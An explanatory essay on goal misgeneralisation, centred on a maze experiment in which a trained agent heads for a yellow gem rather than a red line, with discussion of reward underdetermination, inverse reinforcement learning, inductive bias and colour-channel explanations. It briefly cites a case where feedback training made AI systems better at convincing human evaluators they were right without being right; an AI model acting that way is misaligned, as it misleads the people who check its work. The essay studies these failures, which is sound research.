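# Colour or shape: why reward alone cannot specify a goal, and whether telling the agent can

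## The maze experiment and its background

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a rule that its designer wrote in advance turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and training changes the agent so that its reward goes up. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train an agent to find its way through mazes to a yellow diagonal line. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. Each object matched the original goal in only one respect, the gem in colour and the red line in shape, and the agent went to the gem most of the time.

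Training had given the agent no reason to favour colour over shape or the reverse, because every object that had earned it a reward was a yellow line. Whether going to the gem is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, and the reward carried no information about that. If the designer wanted lines, the agent has shown what AI safety researchers call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designer did not intend.

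### The game and the training

The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built it to test whether agents learn skills or merely memorise levels, and described it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. An algorithm generates the levels, so their number is practically unlimited. In the Maze game, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line, placed at a random spot in each maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) revisited the experiment with the same code in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They report that the mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares and that the background textures also change from level to level.

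The *reward function* $R(s, a, s')$ is a rule that takes the state before a move, the move itself and the state after it, and returns a number. Here the agent gets +10 when the mouse reaches the line, which also ends the episode (one attempt at one maze). It gets nothing for anything else, and the episode ends after 500 steps if the mouse hasn't reached the line. Training also multiplies a reward by 0.999 for each step taken to reach it, so ten points at step 10 count as 9.9 and ten points at step 500 count as about 6.1. This slightly favours short routes.

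Training changes the *policy*, the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. The agent observes an image of 64 by 64 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 12,288 numbers in all. The image shows the whole maze at every step, as *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) points out, so the agent never has to explore to bring an object into view. The output is in effect a choice among four moves. A feedforward neural network, in which signals run from input to output without loops, maps the image to a move. It has no memory of earlier steps, so any goal the agent has must be stored in the network's weights, as a disposition to respond to certain patterns of pixels.

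Langosco and colleagues trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect experience and adjusting the weights to make moves that turned out better than expected more probable. It clips the adjustment so that no single batch of experience can change the policy very much.

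The *training distribution* is the population of situations that training draws from. For this agent, it consists of mazes of many sizes and layouts, each containing one object to reach, always a yellow line. The agents in the paper trained on 100,000 such levels over 200 million steps. A new maze with a yellow line would still belong to this distribution. The gem-and-line mazes do not, because the training generator never produces them. Testing on them is therefore *out of distribution*, and it separates features that always occurred together in training. Langosco and colleagues never trained the agent on these mazes, so its choice between the gem and the line shows what it had already learned.

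### The result

Langosco and colleagues report that the agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which joins any two squares by exactly one route. If the red line is on the route to the gem, an agent heading for the gem touches the line first, so researchers can't tell from the contact which one it was heading for.

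As described, the exclusion runs in one direction only, so there must also be mazes in which an agent heading for the red line would run into the gem on the way. That probably raises the figure somewhat, but it is hard to see it producing such a large majority. Chance is not a plausible explanation either. If the 102 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 81% to 94%, far from an even split. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner. Langosco and colleagues also state that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights.

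In an earlier version of the work, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained the agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. They report that it "almost always" went to the star, but give no percentage. In the 2022 version the agent chose the gem, even though the gem was then the unfamiliar shape. A general preference for gems, perhaps because they are large or easy to see, therefore cannot explain both results, but a preference for yellow can. Both versions tested only yellow against red, so "colour over shape" is a rather broad name for the finding.

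### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using two objectives. The intended objective is the reward $R$ that the agent trained on, and the behavioural objective is the reward $R'$ that it appears to pursue in the new situation. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of $R$ out of distribution because it still acts capably but pursues a different $R'$.

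"Appears to pursue" needs some discipline, since one can find a purpose in almost any behaviour after the fact. The formal definition supplies it by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the path the agent took. One explanation treats the policy as an agent with some goal, the other as a "device", a fixed set of responses to what lies in front of it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

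Here $\eta$ is the prior weight of each goal or device. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths leading straight to the goal's former location, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. This shows that the formula separates clear, hand-built cases. The researchers concede that the calculations quickly become intractable in large environments, and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down.

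In practice researchers use a simpler check. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes one for a related game in which a mouse learns to find cheese in the corner of a maze. When the cheese moves and the mouse misses it, researchers score the same policy again on a second reward, not used in training, that gives +1 for reaching the corner. If the policy scores well, it has kept its skills and is using them to pursue a different goal. The gem-and-line test already includes such a check, because an agent that gets through an unfamiliar maze to reach a gem can clearly still navigate.

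Loss of capability is a different failure, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it lost capability, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it showed goal misgeneralisation, following this partner just as skilfully and collecting penalty after penalty, although its past rewards were among its inputs. It scored far worse than random movement would have.

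Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly written reward, which researchers call reward misspecification. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. The feedback itself rewarded the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues say that feedback is incorrect under misspecification, while under goal misgeneralisation it is correct but compatible with more than one goal. A system with a misspecified reward does well on that reward while behaving badly, whereas a misgeneralising agent, in the new situation, does poorly on the reward it was trained on.

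Checking the reward function for errors therefore does not help with the second problem, because an audit of every +10 the maze agent received would find nothing wrong.

### Whether the agent made a mistake

The maze result does not yet fit the definition, because the definition requires an intended objective and the experiment doesn't specify one. A designer who rewarded the agent for reaching yellow lines could have had any of at least three objectives in mind. The table shows the reward each object should get under each objective.

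| Object | Designer meant "yellow things" | Designer meant "lines" | Designer meant "yellow lines only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Yellow gem (test) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Red line (test) | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The first row is the same throughout, so training could not distinguish the three. If the designer meant yellow things, the agent that goes to the gem has generalised correctly, and 89% is a good score. If the designer meant lines, the same agent has competently reached a worthless object and passed the one that mattered, which is goal misgeneralisation in the full sense.

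The last column is more awkward because, if only yellow lines count, no policy can earn any reward in the test maze. Read literally, the definition of Langosco and colleagues would still apply, since reward is low and the behaviour is goal-directed. But it seems odd to blame an agent for missing a goal that was not available. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do so. No agent can meet that condition in a maze without a yellow line, so the maze result then counts as misgeneralisation only if the designer meant the shape.

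In the caption to the 2022 experiment, the agent's behaviour counts as a failure only if it was meant to collect lines and not gems. The 2021 version has a similar condition about a gem-collecting agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek add the same condition when they describe the result. The experiment still seems a reasonable example of the failure, because it isolates one part of the problem. Someone who saw the yellow line would have to ask what the agent was meant to collect. In many other examples the intended goal is obvious to any human onlooker, which makes it tempting to suppose that it was obvious from the training too.

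This result raises two questions. The first is why the agent preferred colour to shape. The reward didn't favour either, so the cause must lie in the network, the training method or the form of the input. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later traced much of the preference to the input, since the image reaches the network as separate colour channels, at a resolution that often loses a thin line.

The second question is whether an instruction such as "go to the line, whatever its colour" can specify the goal when the reward could not. Nobody could have given this agent an instruction, because its only input is a picture. Its designers could have added mazes in which the right colour and the right shape belonged to different objects. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, including a small share of varied levels helped greatly. But someone has to foresee which features will separate and then build the levels,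 which takes much more work than writing a sentence. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that agents built on large language models escape the ambiguity because people can tell them which feature matters.

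## Why reward leaves the goal open, and what fills the gap

Four objects are enough to state the maze agent's ambiguity exactly: a yellow line, a red line, a yellow gem and a red gem. With the objects in that order, a reward function is a list of four numbers, one for reaching each object. A designer who wants yellow things and a designer who wants lines would write

$$R_{\text{yellow}} = (10,\ 0,\ 10,\ 0), \qquad R_{\text{line}} = (10,\ 10,\ 0,\ 0).$$

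The lists differ in the second and third places, and training only ever uses the first.

### Two rewards, one training run

An episode's *return* is its reward after discounting for time. If the mouse reaches object $o$ at step $T$, the return is $0.999^{T}R(o)$, and if it reaches nothing the return is zero. The score of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $R$ is its average return over the training mazes, $J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[0.999^{T}R(o)]$. In training $o$ is always the yellow line, for which both lists give 10, so

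$$J_{R_{\text{yellow}}}(\pi) = J_{R_{\text{line}}}(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

The two designers agree on the score of every policy, good or bad, whether it heads for yellow, heads for lines or walks into walls.

The two reward functions can also produce the same agent, which is a stronger result than finished agents earning equal reward. PPO computes its weight updates from the rewards it receives, and the two functions return the same reward at every step of training. If the two designers use the same random seed, on a machine that repeats its arithmetic exactly, they get the same network, with identical weights. In a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, that network behaves the same way for both designers, so it can't suit both.

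Bayes' rule expresses the same thing in terms of evidence. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each hypothesis made the data:

$$\frac{P(\text{yellow}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{line}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{yellow})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{line})}\times\frac{P(\text{yellow})}{P(\text{line})}$$

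Every yellow line earns +10 under either goal, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who thought "yellow" three times as probable as "line" before training should still think so after 200 million steps. More episodes of the same kind would not change the odds. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well and so gives no reason to choose between them.

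A single maze of a different kind could distinguish between the two goals, which 100,000 mazes of the same kind cannot do. If the mouse touches a red line and receives +10, the "yellow" hypothesis is ruled out, because that event has zero probability if the goal is yellow. Anything more probable under one goal than under another is *disambiguating evidence*. This can include a sentence that names the goal, if the agent can understand it.

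With the yellow line fixed at 10, each of the other three objects can be worth 10 or nothing, so eight reward functions fit the training perfectly, from "only yellow lines" to "any object at all". If an agent reliably passes up the red line for the yellow gem in the gem-and-line test, that still leaves two of the eight, "yellow things" and "anything except a red line".

### The same problem in reverse

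Researchers had already met this difficulty from the other direction. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer watches an agent behave and tries to work out what reward it is pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards that would make an observed policy optimal. Suppose the environment has a fixed number of states and $R$ lists the reward for each. $P_\pi$ is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the observed policy, $P_a$ is the same table if the agent takes action $a$ instead, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The policy is optimal exactly when

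$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The term $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect from that state if it keeps to its policy. The inequality requires that no other move leads to more valuable states than the policy's move. Each row is a linear constraint on $R$, so the rewards that fit usually fill a region. That region always contains $R = 0$, under which every policy is optimal because every policy earns zero reward. Ng and Russell proposed choosing within the region by a rule of thumb, such as taking the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives, which adds a preference that the observations did not supply.

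Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) point out that the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, since one is the other shifted and rescaled. They call this representational unidentifiability. Under what they call experimental unidentifiability, two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the observer watched. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest route to a square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square $y$ that lies on one of the shortest routes. Rearranging the walls resolves this, because the agent's behaviour in one new layout shows that it values $y$, and in another that it prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and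 $y$ at most four.

The ambiguity between colour and shape is a case of experimental unidentifiability. No change of units turns (10, 0, 10, 0) into (10, 10, 0, 0), and the two reward functions differ in any maze that contains a red line or a yellow gem.

Amin and Singh propose varying the environment, and they prove that this can work well. If an experimenter can rearrange the environment at will, the number of experiments needed to recover the reward to any chosen precision, apart from its units, grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. But in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, with one square worth 10 and five squares worth 1, even their best attempt using a single environment misjudged some square by more than 5. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that with only one environment, the ambiguity remains even when a human acts in the same environment as the learner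 and can actively help it. It also resolves the ambiguity through multiple tasks.

Observing one environment more completely does not always identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward can remain unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They offer a resolution for problems with entropy regularisation, where the agent also gets a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random. Such an agent takes better actions more often, so the frequencies of its actions give information about how much better some are than others.

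Langosco and colleagues draw the comparison with inverse reinforcement learning, and I think it holds for the likelihoods but not for what happens next.

An observer who cannot tell two rewards apart can keep considering both until more data arrives. Training, however, produces a single network, which will go somewhere in a maze with a gem and a red line even if its training reward doesn't determine which one is the goal.

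### Why more varied mazes never finish the job

Adding mazes with red lines and yellow gems would separate the rivals that a designer has thought of, but no finite set of mazes separates all possible rivals, for a reason that the philosopher Nelson Goodman set out in 1954 with an invented colour word. *The New Riddle of Induction* (Chart, 1997) gives the original definition, in which a thing is "grue" if it is green and was first observed before 1 January 2000, or if it is blue and was not observed before then. Every emerald seen before 2000 was both green and grue, so the record supported "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two disagree about every emerald found afterwards.

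One grue-like goal for the maze agent is "reach yellow things in the first 100,000 levels and red things in all others". This goal earns full reward in training. If the designer adds another 100,000 levels to rule it out, the same goal with its boundary at 200,000 still earns full reward. Nobody expects a network to learn such a goal, but the training data don't rule out goals of this kind.

Cohnitz and Rossberg (2024), in an encyclopedia entry on Goodman, write that learning by induction requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which one may extend from observed cases to new ones, from other predicates. Simplicity does not settle which predicates are projectible, because what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date and that of "green" seems not to. But in a language whose basic words are "grue" and its mirror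 image "bleen" (blue if first observed before 2000, green if later), the definition of "green" needs a date, because a green thing is grue if first observed before 2000 and bleen if later.

The features a neural network can easily represent depend first on the form of its input. An image made of red, green and blue values encodes colour almost directly, while a shape is a relation among many pixels. If the network instead received the same mazes as outlines without colour, it could not represent "yellow" but could easily represent "line".

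### Inductive bias and its sources

Something must therefore choose among the solutions that fit. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, called it bias in 1980 and defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Researchers now usually call it *inductive bias*. The word does not imply unfairness or error, and a learner without any such bias could not generalise. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, mention "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner does better than any other when results are averaged uniformly over all possible problems. A bias can therefore help only on the problems that actually come up.

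Gordon and desJardins illustrate the choice with colour and shape. A learner has to work out which blocks are stable on a table. It sees a small blue cube stay put and a small red sphere roll off. A learner biased towards size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable, while one that considers only shape will conclude that cubes are. Both conclusions fit both examples, but they give different predictions for a small blue sphere. Shape is the right choice here only because rolling depends on shape, which the two examples don't establish.

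Representational bias fixes the hypotheses a learner can express, and procedural bias fixes the order in which it searches through them. In a neural network, representational bias comes mostly from the input encoding and the architecture. The encoding determines what information a single input number can carry, and the architecture determines which combinations of those numbers are easy to compute. A convolutional network, for instance, slides the same small filters over the whole image, so it can easily detect local patterns wherever they occur. The starting weights, the optimiser and the order of the training examples act more like procedural biases. The starting weights determine which features happen to influence the output before training. The optimiser, the rule for changing the weights, determines how fast each influence grows, and the order of examples determines which feature is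 useful first.

A model with only two weights shows how a model can come to rely on one feature even though another predicts equally well. Suppose it must answer +1 or −1. It receives a colour signal of size 2 and a shape signal of size 1, and in training both always have the sign of the right answer. Its output is $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$, where $x_c$ and $x_s$ are the signals and $w_c$ and $w_s$ are the weights. Any weights with $2w_c + w_s = 1$ fit the training data perfectly. The pair (1/2, 0) uses colour alone, the pair (0, 1) uses shape alone, and infinitely many other pairs use both.

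Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the signal it multiplies. Starting from zero, the colour weight therefore grows twice as fast as the shape weight, and training stops at $w_c = 2/5$ and $w_s = 1/5$. Colour now contributes 4/5 of the output and shape 1/5. When the two signals disagree for the first time, the output has size 3/5 and the same sign as the colour signal. This happens because the colour signal was stronger, even though no training example favoured colour over shape. Once the two weights together had removed the error, there was no error left to make the shape weight grow.

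The starting weights also matter. If they are (0, 1), the error is already zero, so training changes nothing and shape determines the output whenever colour and shape conflict. Real networks are far more complicated, and "size of signal" only roughly represents how easily a network can extract a feature, but image classifiers show much the same pattern.

### Easy features in image classifiers

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built a training set in which colour, shape, scale and orientation predicted the class equally well. All the images in a class shared one colour, one shape, one range of sizes and one range of angles. Each image showed a simple figure on a black background and measured 64 by 64 pixels, the same size as the maze agent's images. The researchers then tested the trained networks on images that mixed the features, such as a small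 blue triangle whose size belonged to the first class, shape to the second and colour to the third.

For each feature, Scimeca and colleagues measured how often the network's answer agreed with it over all the combinations. With three classes, a network that follows colour alone scores 100% on colour and 33.3% on each of the other features, where it agrees only by chance. They trained three quite different architectures from ten random starting points each, and all three scored near 100% on colour. A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer scored at the 33.3% chance level on everything else, while ResNet20, a convolutional network, also made some use of scale, shape and orientation. When the researchers removed colour from the set of predictive features, scale became the dominant feature.

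They also prove a counterpart of the two-reward result. Networks that follow colour on every combination of colour and shape fit the training set, and so do networks that follow shape on every combination, but no network belongs to both groups. So something other than fit must determine which group a trained network ends up in.

Their explanation is simplicity. They estimated each feature's complexity by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn it with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, and 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Earlier theoretical work suggests that when a network's weights are set at random, the probability of getting a particular function $f$ is at most roughly $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of $f$ and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Simple functions can thus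 take up far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones. For a network, the prior odds in Bayes' rule then compare how much of that space each kind of solution occupies.

Two further experiments by Scimeca and colleagues support this. They disturbed the weights of a network that followed shape and retrained it on the ambiguous data. The network drifted towards colour, and it drifted further after larger disturbances. They also traced a path through weight space from a colour-following network to an orientation-following one, along which every network fits the training data. The networks kept following colour until close to the orientation-following end.

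The explanation accounts for colour's lead better than for the rest of the order. The networks choose scale over shape, and scale needs fewer parameters, but shape was more robust than scale in the disturbance experiment. The parameter counts are also specific to one family of networks, and training by gradient descent differs from drawing weights at random.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, extends the idea from features to goals. A goal that takes fewer parameters to specify leaves more parameters free to vary, so training should be more likely to find it. The post presents this as a guess and reports no experiment. A reader suggests in a comment that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how much of the parameter space each solution fills.

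Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, provide some evidence on where that order might come from, because they examined networks before and after training. They generated 100,000 images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, then fitted a linear classifier, called a decoder, to recover each feature from a network's internal activations. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the decoder recovered colour most easily, then shape, then texture. This held for two standard convolutional architectures, AlexNet and ResNet-50.

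The networks next trained on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. When those features were colour and shape, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from AlexNet after training. Shape was much harder to decode, and in some layers it was harder than before training. When the features were shape and texture, shape was easier to decode. In each pair, the feature that was easier to decode after training had also been easier to decode before it.

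A decoder can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network's answers depend on it. Another of their experiments tested dependence directly. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which requires combining digits non-linearly. The hard feature matched the correct label 90% of the time, while the researchers varied the reliability of the easy one. By the time the easy feature's reliability reached 80%, a small network trained on 256 examples relied on it more than on the hard feature. The network favoured the less reliable feature because it was easier to learn.

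Older work on photographs gives a different ranking of features. In 2017 Ritter and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tended to match new objects by shape rather than colour. Hermann and Lampinen summarise later work by Geirhos and colleagues, which found that standard ImageNet networks classify objects by texture rather than shape, while people do the reverse. Altering the training images reduced this texture bias. Hermann and Kornblith showed in 2019 that shape was nonetheless easier to decode than texture from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet network, so those layers contained shape information whether or not the network's classifications depended on it.

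So colour beats shape among coloured figures on a black background, but the order is reversed among photographs. Texture beats shape in photographs but loses to it in Hermann and Lampinen's generated images. These studies used different measures, so any single comparison should be treated with caution, but together they suggest that a colour bias belongs to a particular learner trained on particular stimuli, not to neural networks in general. The order may change if the colours are harder to tell apart, or if the shapes are larger and more distinct.

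A network may also rely on a cue that isn't on the researcher's list. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. Ethnicity had the most influence, followed by gender and then age. But none of the three accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on images where the features went together, and the researchers suspect that the networks had also found a cue that nobody had labelled.

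### When bias outweighs reward

Some researchers argue that inductive bias does much more than choose among the policies that earn the most reward, which is the role suggested so far. Another version of the maze experiment, in which the goal is a piece of cheese, offers good evidence for this. If the cheese is always in the top-right corner during training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward, and the agent learns to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a larger region at the top right, and varied the size of that region.

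With a larger region the tie disappears. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of a 5 × 5 region, it sits in the corner only one time in 25, so an agent that goes to the corner and stays there misses most of the reward it would get by going to the cheese. Langosco and colleagues found that widening the region helped, but that the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which they call somewhat surprising. When tested with the cheese elsewhere in the maze, an agent trained on the 5 × 5 region did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. If reward came first and bias only settled ties, the agent should have gone to the cheese wherever it was.

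One explanation is that bias can outweigh evidence, as it did when Hermann and Lampinen's network relied on the 80% feature over the 90% one. Another is that there were more candidate goals than "cheese" and "corner". A policy of heading for the top right and turning towards the cheese once it is near would collect nearly as much training reward as "go to the cheese", because in training the cheese is always near the top right. Reward would therefore still barely distinguish the two policies. This would also explain the mixed behaviour in the test, where the corner and nearby cheese can pull the agent in different directions. The critics similarly describe the agent as having several goals that different situations activate. The two explanations are compatible, and the behaviour alone is not enough to choose between them.

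Either way, the Bayesian account needs two amendments. The prior has to range over whole policies, including mixtures such as "corner, then cheese", and not just over goals that a person can name in a word or two. And training need not give evidence its full weight. A rough way to express this is to take logarithms of Bayes' rule and multiply the evidence by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\log(\text{odds after}) = \log(\text{odds before}) + \lambda \sum_i \log\frac{P(e_i\mid\text{cheese})}{P(e_i\mid\text{corner})}$$

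Here $e_i$ is what happens in the $i$-th episode. An ideal reasoner has $\lambda = 1$, and a learner that keeps its early habits behaves as though $\lambda$ were smaller. In practice $\lambda$ would not be constant, because weight updates shrink once a policy is doing well, so later episodes tend to count for less than early ones.

This objection does not change the main result for colour and shape, because every episode has a likelihood ratio of 1, the logarithm of 1 is zero, and zero times any $\lambda$ is still zero. It does affect how many varied examples are needed to fix the problem. An ideal reasoner would give up "yellow" after one maze with a rewarded red line, but a trained network may need many, and it is hard to say in advance how many. In CoinRun, varying just 2% of the levels helped a lot, while in the cheese maze the agent kept relying on location even when the cheese was hardly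 ever in the corner.

The objection also affects how to interpret the maze agent's choice of the yellow gem in 89% of trials. The agent may be responding to both colour and shape, with more weight on colour, rather than pursuing the goal "yellow" and sometimes making mistakes. The two-weight model, which settled at 4/5 and 1/5, combined the two features in this way.

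## What makes maze agents follow colour or shape

An agent that goes to a yellow gem may be responding to only one of the image's three colour channels. Yellow has high values in both the red and green channels, so an agent could learn to find yellow lines from either one alone. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and concluded that the apparent preference for colour over shape comes largely from an arbitrary choice between channels. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents in a differently designed maze and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

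### Problems with the original objects

The original game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a 25 × 25 maze, this leaves each square two or three pixels wide. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked 100 randomly chosen levels, the shrinking had erased the line in about half of them and the gem in about 20%. The agent therefore had no visible red line to choose in many of the original tests. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

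Hidden lines can explain only part of the original 89%. Imagine an agent with no preference, which goes to whichever object it can see and picks at random when it can see both or neither. Since the gem is visible 80% of the time and the line 50%, this agent would reach the gem first at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.5) = 0.65,$$

whether or not the two objects tend to vanish in the same mazes. That is well short of 89%, and an agent that preferred lines would score lower still. An agent that cared only about yellow, going to every gem it could see and otherwise having even odds, would score 90%. With visibility rates this rough, the close match may be luck. But it does mean that the remaining 11% of trials need not reflect any pull from shape.

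Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the game to remove these problems. Every maze is 5 × 5, so both shapes remain recognisable after the shrinking, and every object has a pure colour, with each channel at either 0 or 255. The mazes have no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. The rebuild also cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. Training hundreds of agents would have been hard without this speedup.

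### Measuring preference and capability

In most of their experiments, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed, which also determined the training levels, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 unseen levels. They measured an agent's preference as the share of levels in which it reached a given object before the other, and its capability by the average length of its episodes. Trained agents take about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent that moves at random takes 96, so long episodes indicate lost capability.

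An agent that pursues only the gem will still sometimes step on the line first by accident. To measure how often this happens, the researchers put an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. They therefore count reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it, 20% as a full preference for the other object, and 50% as no preference.

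### Changing the colour of the line

The first 100 agents trained on yellow lines against the game's usual textured backgrounds. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered them a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem and remained capable, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but were just as capable.

When a green line replaced the red one, many of the agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Nearly all of these agents appear to follow colour in the red-line test, but many of them appear to follow shape in the green-line test. The choice of goal can also depend on the random seed, since two agents with the same training procedure went to different objects with equal skill in the green-line test. With a blue line, some agents lost capability.

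Red and green each share one channel with yellow, so it's odd that their results differed so much. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background textures caused the difference, because their colours are unevenly spread over the three channels and can make an object harder to detect in some of them. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the red-line and green-line results became much more alike. A grey background also removed the difference, although more agents lost capability on it.

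### What one channel contains

A numerical example with a black background illustrates the channel explanation. In red, green and blue values, yellow is (255, 255, 0), pure red is (255, 0, 0) and pure green is (0, 255, 0). Two agents train on yellow lines, one using only the green channel and the other only the red. Each receives a line of 255s surrounded by zeros, so each can earn full reward. The table shows what remains of the test objects in each agent's channel.

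| Test | Agent that reads only green | Agent that reads only red |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Gem at 255, no line | Line and gem both at 255 |
| Green line or yellow gem | Line and gem both at 255 | Gem at 255, no line |
| Red line or green line | Green line only | Red line only |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Gem at 255, no line | Gem at 255, no line |

The green-reading agent goes to the gem in the first test because the gem is the only object in its input. In the second test, the green line produces the same pattern in its channel as the yellow line did in training, so the agent goes to the line. An observer would conclude from the first test alone that the agent follows colour, but from the second alone that it follows shape. The red-reading agent behaves the other way round. An apparent preference for colour or shape can therefore come from the channel an agent happened to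 use.

This explanation still requires the agents to have some sensitivity to shape. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that sought out any bright object would have no reason to favour the line. If it reliably goes to the line, it must have learnt something about the line's shape in that channel. Such an agent chooses by shape, but only among the objects it can detect in the channel. The red-line test therefore doesn't show that these agents ignore shape, because some of them may not have been able to detect the line at all.

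Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the explanation by giving the agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green line. An agent that relies on the green channel should prefer the green line to the red one, and should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two lines, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. A linear regression of gem-over-red-line preference on green-over-red preference gave an R² of 0.56, so an agent's preference between the lines accounts for a little over half of the variation in how often it chooses the gem. This is good evidence that channels are a major cause, though the researchers had expected a stronger relationship.

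### Agents that do not fit the explanation

Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe one agent, named Agent-8894 after its random seed, that preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that responded only to green would rank the red line last. They suggest that Agent-8894 may have learnt to follow the line's shape, with a weaker preference for green.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain the behaviour of one group of 100 agents. They trained these agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel contains the goal, so they expected no goal misgeneralisation. But when they tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each object. Both objects have 255 in the red channel and only the yellow one is a line, so an agent that relied on the red channel should have gone to the line. Perhaps some agents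 had learnt that the goal contains no green, which would count against yellow, but that is a guess.

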